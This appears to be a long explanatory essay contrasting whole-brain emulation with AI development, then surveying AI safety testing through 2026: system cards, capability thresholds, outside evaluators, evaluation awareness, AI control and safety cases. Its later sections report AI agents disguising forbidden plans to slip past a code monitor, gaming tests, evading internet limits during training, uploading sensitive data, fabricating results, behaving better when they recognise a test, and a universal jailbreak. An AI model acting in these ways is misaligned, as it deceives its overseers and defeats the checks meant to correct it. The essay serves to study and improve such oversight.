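Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but they still can't reproduce the worm's full behaviour. When researchers used light to activate its neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from what researchers would predict from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

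Recording a living brain would supply many of the missing numbers, but nobody has yet recorded every spike from over 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, but are too slow to capture individual spikes. In mice, light gives clear images only to a depth of about a millimetre, and the largest recordings cover about a million of the 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain will never be feasible.

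A human emulation would depend on working out how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. The size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which gives some reason for hope. But electron microscopes still show very little of the chemistry, which was already a worry in 2008.

Learning is even harder to emulate. Because scanning destroys the brain, nobody can scan the same synapses again a week later to see how they changed. Most simulations hold the connections fixed, so they can't form lasting memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with an AI's help, suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would gradually diverge from the original person, much as chronic drug use changes someone. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, which relied on the copy keeping that person's values.

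### What the simulations reproduce

Each of these models does something real, but none comes close to reproducing a whole animal.

| Animal | What the model contains | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 2024 | 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body | Zigzag crawling guided by a chemical |
| Fly, 2024 | Over 127,000 simple neurons, wired from the FlyWire map | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
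| Mouse, 2025 | A neural network trained on recordings from the visual cortex, without a wiring diagram | Neurons' responses to new films |
| Human, 2024 | 86 billion simple neurons, with connections estimated from ordinary brain scans | Slow signals that average over many neurons |

The fly model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, is the most impressive because it has so little room for adjustment. Every neuron follows the rule above with identical settings, and Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, W. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, including which neurons respond to particular tastes. Wiring alone therefore explains quite a lot in a fly. But the model has no hormones or learning, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates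 them.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is senior scientist, claimed the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a simulated body. Its virtual fly walked, groomed itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was based on the 2024 one, and that Eon had not released the new part connecting it to the body. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, not the nerve cord, so something else had to turn the brain's signals into leg movements. Eon used an existing simulated body, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, and earlier versions of that body could already walk. Outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the copied brain until they can examine the connection.

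The male fly map includes the nerve cord, which removes part of this difficulty. Within days of its publication, people had made demonstrations in which a fly based on the map appeared to fly in Minecraft and play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the source code and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations he could check had no complete loop from senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song and couldn't play others.

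### The computers came first

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's faster projection, a $1 billion project could have reached 10²² operations a second by about 2022, enough for a fairly detailed emulation of a human brain. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, and machines of its class cost around $600 million, so the projection was too optimistic by a factor of several thousand.

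Simpler models need much less computing power. The memo's figure for a model with five compartments per neuron is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second before any savings, which is within reach of the largest AI data centres. Memory is then the tighter limit, because the computer has to store the state of well over a hundred trillion synapses. The memo's rough estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips per emulated person. It forecasts that AI computing power worldwide will equal 40 million of these chips by the end of 2026, which could run about 2,000 emulated people at 20,000 chips each.

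The human simulation in the table used 14,012 chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders could simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but nobody knew how the neurons in a human brain are connected.

### Overtaken by text

Language models needed the same kind of chips as brain emulation but no brain scanner. They were trained on text that people had already written and stored on computers. Developers could also train a network to predict a sentence without understanding how a person had produced it.

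Zanichelli and colleagues explain what this shortcut leaves out by imagining a language model trained on someone's diary. They call it a simulation because it reproduces what the diarist wrote without the brain processes that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The difference hardly matters for most commercial purposes, such as drafting a contract, but it matters a great deal for the safety argument, because an AI that writes as a kind person would may not share that person's motives.

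Far more money went to AI, the quicker route, than to brain emulation. The memo puts funding specifically for emulation at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI, a ratio of roughly one to 10,000. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The American government's main programme for mapping brain connections began in 2023 with $150 million over five years, about twice what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

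More money alone might not have been enough. The Blue Brain Project started building a digital rodent brain in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion over a decade. According to a guide from the State of Brain Emulation Report project, several of Blue Brain's original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". Blue Brain eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail, but it still had no map of their connections and had to infer them largely from which branches lay close together.

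AI developers also had a commercial advantage. A mediocre language model is useful, so people will pay for it and investors will fund a better one, while hardly anybody will pay for a partial emulation of a mouse brain.

### Did half a brain lead to AI?

Bostrom's fear that half-finished emulation research would lead to a brain-inspired AI hasn't come true so far. The idea of simple units with adjustable connections came to artificial neural networks from biology, but decades before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains despite the similar terminology. The memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

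Recently, AI has helped brain mappers, by tracing neurons, more than neuroscience has helped AI. Developers still built AI they understand poorly, which was part of Bostrom's worry, but they needed little neuroscience to do it.

### The remaining hopes

The roadmap's timetable ran to about mid-century, so emulation isn't obviously late. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still calls it a matter of "when, not if", probably a few decades away. The trouble for the safety strategy is that it needed emulation to come before other kinds of advanced AI.

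Some supporters hope that AI will speed up the work. The memo's author agrees that a superintelligent AI could trace neurons almost for free and design much better experiments, but people or robots would still have to grow cells, slice tissue and test the method on mice. Even with $10 billion of equipment and no failures, that would take about six months, and more likely over a year. These estimates are rough, but whatever the exact numbers, if emulation needs a superintelligent AI to finish it, people must already have dealt with the risk that emulation was supposed to avoid.

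Emulation also appeals to people who want to slow AI down and need a plan for the time gained. This is the better case for it, because a pause could again make it possible for emulation to arrive before advanced AI. Moving even 1% of AI's money to brain research would multiply emulation's funding about a hundredfold. But a pause of two or three years would be much too short on the Allen Institute's estimate. Governments would have to enforce a longer one while letting emulation laboratories keep tens of thousands of the same chips that train AI.

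Hanson published *The Age of Em* four years after deep learning took off, so he didn't give up on emulation when neural networks began to work. His forecast depends on emulations being the first software that can do most human jobs, which now looks unlikely. His economics of copying has held up better, since companies already run hundreds of copies of one model and stop paying for them when the work is done.

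### A test with flies

The most useful result would show that a scan preserves something an individual animal has learned. Researchers could train some flies to avoid a smell, leave others untrained, then scan them all and give the scans to a team that doesn't know which is which. The team would build an emulation from each scan and test how it responds to the smell. With ten flies, each equally likely to have been trained or not, the team would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sorting them all correctly by guessing. At $100 a neuron, ten whole brains would cost $140 million, so it would make sense to start with the region that stores memories of smells.

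Success would show that translation works for learned behaviour as well as for inborn reflexes. The emulations would then have to go on learning for days as real flies do, because a copy that starts out right but drifts is not much use for safety. After that, the same test would have to work in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues think a mouse emulation would probably bring massive investment in a human one. Eon says it will have a mouse emulation within two years, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

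## Can safety be learned by testing?

Brain emulation would have produced a mind whose values people already knew something about. Without it, developers have built AI systems first and then found out how they behave, much as Goertzel proposed in 2010. The leading companies now test each major model before release and publish the results in a report called a system card.

The tests follow a safety framework, in which the company lists the abilities that concern it and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found that they set conditions for halting development and called for tests during training, before release and after release. The law now covers some of these practices. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices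 fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

### One model's tests

Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, is a fairly typical case. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four main dangers.

| Danger | What Anthropic concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model may help people make known weapons (threshold CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2) | Kept the expanded biological safeguards it had built for earlier models |
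| Faster AI research | The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not doubled the pace of progress for any sustained period | Treated the threshold as not reached |
| Cyberattacks | The model equals or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 on every reported test but shows no sign of developing new kinds of attack | Filtered requests more strictly than usual for a time |
| Misalignment | The risk of catastrophe is "low" | Released the model |

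The filters matter because the model's own judgement is not very reliable. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra protections that customers get, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. In the released product, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles most cybersecurity work, and a separate program checks a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Security professionals and biologists can apply for wider access.

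For biology, Anthropic has teams of experts work on a difficult problem with the model's help, and other experts grade their reports. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without AI would have taken 8.4 working days for the work done with Opus 5.5 and 15 for the work done with Mythos 5.2. But no report written with any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that neither model had reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic never said what score would have changed its mind. The complaint is reasonable, because a threshold is easy to move if nobody has defined it in advance.

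To test for misalignment, Anthropic relies heavily on an automated audit, in which the model faces simulated users and situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Opus 5.5 had the best results so far. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that the model tried to get round its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

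Even a perfect score on 2,000 scenarios would leave room for rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about

3 / n.

If a model passes 2,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.15%. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could therefore still fail 1,500 times daily. This limit holds only if the test scenarios resemble real use.

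Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by adding longer tasks, impossible tasks, and scenarios modelled on real incidents, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The impossible tasks are a sensible addition because the break-in at Hugging Face began with agents looking for a way round tasks they could not complete.

### Outside testers

METR also had ten working days to test Opus 5.5 before its release, and looked mainly at whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One of its five tests was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to METR (2026), Anthropic did not pay for this work but could review and edit the summary. METR also said that it had not checked whether the model met the thresholds in Anthropic's policy or tried to assess the model's alignment. The outside test was therefore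 relevant to only one row of the table, and Anthropic alone assessed the other three.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models' safeguards as well as their hacking ability. In April 2026 its specialists took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a way of phrasing requests that got past the model's limits on cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

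Other groups grade the safety frameworks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an expert panel's grades for seven developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as people. Such grades put some pressure on companies, but a company with a well-written framework can still run poor tests.

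METR had much better access when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic said the details might help other developers go faster.

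The estimate mattered because Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, its own best estimate was 1.88 times. It had repeated the calculation 100 times with slight variations, and 32 of the results were 2 or more. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the threshold. The next day, in a document for its stock-market listing, it announced that it had met the threshold, because the rule also applied to acceleration it expected from future models.

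The measurement did eventually lead to an admission. But a result close to the threshold can't settle the question if the company chooses how to interpret it. The threshold would have been more useful if Anthropic had also agreed beforehand to treat it as crossed once the probability that it had been reached a set level, such as 10%.

### A model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in late September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The decision is good evidence for Goertzel's approach, because OpenAI found a dangerous tendency in a working system without using a mathematical theory of Friendliness, and held the system back before customers could use it.

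By November OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. To know whether OpenAI had removed the fault or only taught the new model to pass the tests, outsiders would need results for both models on tests that OpenAI had not used in training.

Other halts came only after something had gone wrong. In August 2026, following the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, and the company said it would stop training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some training and its outside cyber tests for several weeks that summer. These pauses show that companies will stop temporarily when they see a problem, though Goertzel had doubted that the human race would. They are weaker evidence that safety can be learned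 by testing, because the companies learned of the problems from accidents.

### Letting AI find the remedies

Testing also gives researchers a score to improve, and AI can now do much of that work. In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery, seeking power, and following malicious instructions hidden in a document.

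For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read earlier research and the results of the other agents, then proposed a way of training the model.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
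4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent tried again.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests for each fault by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on only some of the tests. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

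For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with experience of AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

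The comparison favors the agents because the researchers each submitted an idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and includes some luck. Progress was also uneven, and two runs on flattery closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The models had two to seven billion weights, far fewer than leading models, and researchers already knew how to measure every fault.

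About 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most cases, agents retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these were among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. They warn that an AI more strongly driven to score well might cheat more skilfully.

One smaller experiment comes closer to the hard case, in which people need a weaker AI to help make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. It used about 2,400 training examples to raise the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's normal training. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve the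 model's score on this kind of audit, so the figure may overstate how much the model's behaviour had changed elsewhere.

Research is harder to automate when it has no agreed score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of changes. Researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and they raised scores in ways that missed the purpose of the task. In an earlier project, Anthropic also found its automated researchers gaming the tests in ways it had not anticipated, and it concluded that designing good tests was becoming the main bottleneck.

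### When the model knows

All these results assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI systems, and OpenAI studied the problem in September 2025. They trained a version of OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. Its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. It misbehaved less when the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more likely to think it was being tested, and more when they made it less likely to think so. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

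A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *b* be how often a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and *a* how often it recognises a test. If it always behaves well when it recognises one, testers will measure a rate of

(1 − a) × b.

With *b* at 5% and *a* at 20.6%, they would measure about 4%, which is too low but still a clear warning. With *a* at 98%, they would measure 0.1% and probably release the model. The 2025 figure is therefore less alarming than its trend.

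It may also have been too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model, released in February 2026, could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. It mentioned being tested less often than the previous model did, so anyone counting mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limits of its argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

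Testers have found a few ways to deal with models that recognise tests. One is to find the pattern of activity inside the network that goes with recognising a test, and suppress it while the test runs. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Another is to use real situations, as in OpenAI's "deployment simulation", where a new model answers in conversations that users had with an older one. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol with coding tasks from its own staff. In about one in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

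Replayed conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests because people wrote them for their own purposes. They still can't show what the model would do in a situation no user has yet created.

Measuring ability has become difficult too. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure, and at over 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. METR did not regard either figure as robust.

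Companies also use their models to build and grade the tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* cites Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 helped debug the software for its own evaluation when the company was short of time. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the models that grade a Claude model mostly belong to the same family, so they may agree because they share blind spots. Neither paper claims that the tested model was unsafe. Using another company's models as graders would partly address the problem at little expense.

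Goertzel's opponents had objected that experiments with AI could themselves be dangerous. This objection, the least expected, came true in the summer of 2026, when tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic led to break-ins at real organisations. The damage was limited because the models were not very powerful, and companies learned from it, but the people put at risk had not agreed to take part in the tests.

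### The case nobody can rehearse

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the objection to learning by experiment in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can correct mistakes only until AI is able to overpower humanity. Every test takes place before that point, but the result that matters is how AI behaves after it.

A weak AI may only be imitating benevolence, as the institute had already warned. Testers can pretend to give it a chance to win, but then they have to fool a system that may be cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers test every part on the ground, but they can only imitate the conditions the probe will meet in space, where they can't repair it. Many probes have been lost this way.

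Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, had given the best short reply three years earlier. He agreed that people must succeed at the first attempt that really matters, but argued that they can still learn a great deal from earlier failures. Weaker systems can lie, cheat and seek power in small ways, and researchers can study how these habits arise and which kinds of training remove them. The record since then supports him, since researchers now have many examples of AIs deceiving people for their own reasons, where in 2012 they had none.

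How far this helps depends on whether people notice when a method stops working. Suppose that each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of breaking the methods that worked on the last one. The chance that the methods survive ten generations is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

But if researchers notice and repair nine failures out of ten, only 0.5% of generations end with an uncorrected failure, and the chance rises to

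0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95%.

Christiano is optimistic about the repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that nobody can make a repair in the one generation where it matters. They are right about that generation, and Christiano's optimism is right for the others.

Researchers at Redwood Research avoid part of the problem by testing the safeguards instead of the model's intentions. They assume the model is hostile, tell a copy of it to do as much damage as it can without being caught, and measure how often the monitoring catches it. This approach, called AI control, gives useful results even if the model would have behaved well. The researchers don't have to fool the model about whether a situation is real, but the copy does have to try its hardest. The approach also stops being useful when a model becomes so capable that no practical safeguard could contain it.

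Supporters of testing also hope that each generation of AI will help people test the next, as Sonnet 5 did with Opus 4.8. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives four reasons to expect undetected mistakes in such research. Training pushes AI towards the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Those errors may not look like human ones. The AI may rely on arguments that people can't evaluate. And because copies of a model share weights and training, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so using many copies may add little to the judgement of one. Even if every result is correct, someone may combine them into an overconfident assessment.

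### From proof to a constitution

MIRI itself, which had wanted to build the first safe AGI, gave up on producing Friendly AI. Late in 2020 it told supporters that the main research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. It now campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

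The aim of giving AI good values returned in a different form. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, then trains on the improved versions. The model next compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its judgments are used as the reward for reinforcement learning. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution for Claude, which describes the character Anthropic hopes the model will have and explains the reasons.

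This is close to what the institute wanted, because designers try to give an AI good goals before it becomes powerful. But Anthropic states those goals in ordinary English and relies on the model to understand them, and it has no proof that training instils them. Because training might fail to do so, the constitution asks Claude to put safety ahead of its other ethical values for now, which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it should not lie or sabotage the work to stop people from retraining it.

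In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Anthropic asks Claude to object to changes it disagrees with but not to resist them, in case its own values are mistaken. This is a sensible precaution if nobody can be sure the training worked, and it would also let people learn from a failure. But an AI with badly wrong values might not care about this instruction either, so Anthropic depends on tests to check whether Claude has absorbed it.

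### Arguments before training

Written arguments for safety are returning in the form of safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to write them before they continue training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people.

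The idea has appeared in AI before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and to deploy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a promise of an "affirmative case" about the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals.

A safety case requires a company to give a positive reason for believing that its system is safe, whereas a threshold lets the company go ahead unless a test finds a dangerous ability. Under a safety case, a weak or missing test therefore counts against the company.

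Anthropic's August risk report already looks a lot like one. It argues for eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that people would probably catch most of the harm from misalignment in time. It also includes Claude's review of the argument, though Claude has an obvious conflict of interest.

Setting out the claims makes it easier to see how much depends on each. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the conclusion has only a 77% chance (0.95⁵). A well-designed case therefore includes claims that back each other up, so that if the model turns out to be deceptive, monitoring should still catch it. When Mythos 5.2 proved better at covert action than its predecessors, Anthropic accepted that some of its claims had become weaker but said that its conclusion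 had more support than it needed. thezvi broadly agreed, but worried that a company that describes only what has changed since its last report could keep accepting weaker claims until the argument no longer held.

The institute had wanted a proof covering everything a machine might become. A safety case is possible to write because it covers only one system in one setting and can rest on evidence that may turn out to be wrong, but its claims about future behaviour still need support.

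### Does a result carry over?

Developers could find out how well their tests predict real behaviour by forecasting that behaviour before they release a model. A company would give METR or the AI Security Institute a sealed forecast, based only on its tests, of how often the model would break each rule in real use. After three months, the outside body would compare the forecast with the company's records. Forecasts that stayed accurate over several generations of models, including ones with large jumps in ability, would be good evidence that the tests measure more than skill at taking tests. If the forecasts predicted fewer and fewer violations but the real number did not fall, the models would probably be learning to recognise the tests.

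To find out whether people can judge a model much stronger than their tools, researchers need a different experiment. One team would take several copies of a strong model and secretly train half of them to have a serious flaw, such as sabotaging safety research whenever they thought nobody was checking. It would also train those copies to hide the flaw during tests. A second team, with only weaker models to help, would then try to identify the flawed copies.

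Researchers would then repeat the exercise with weaker and weaker assistants. Suppose the second team identifies 95% of the copies correctly when its assistants are one generation behind, and 90% when they are three generations behind. Developers who move up one generation at a time would then have a margin of safety. If the team's accuracy instead fell to 50% with assistants two generations behind, it would be doing no better than chance, and people would be unable to tell a safe model from a dangerous one after a sudden two-generation jump in ability.
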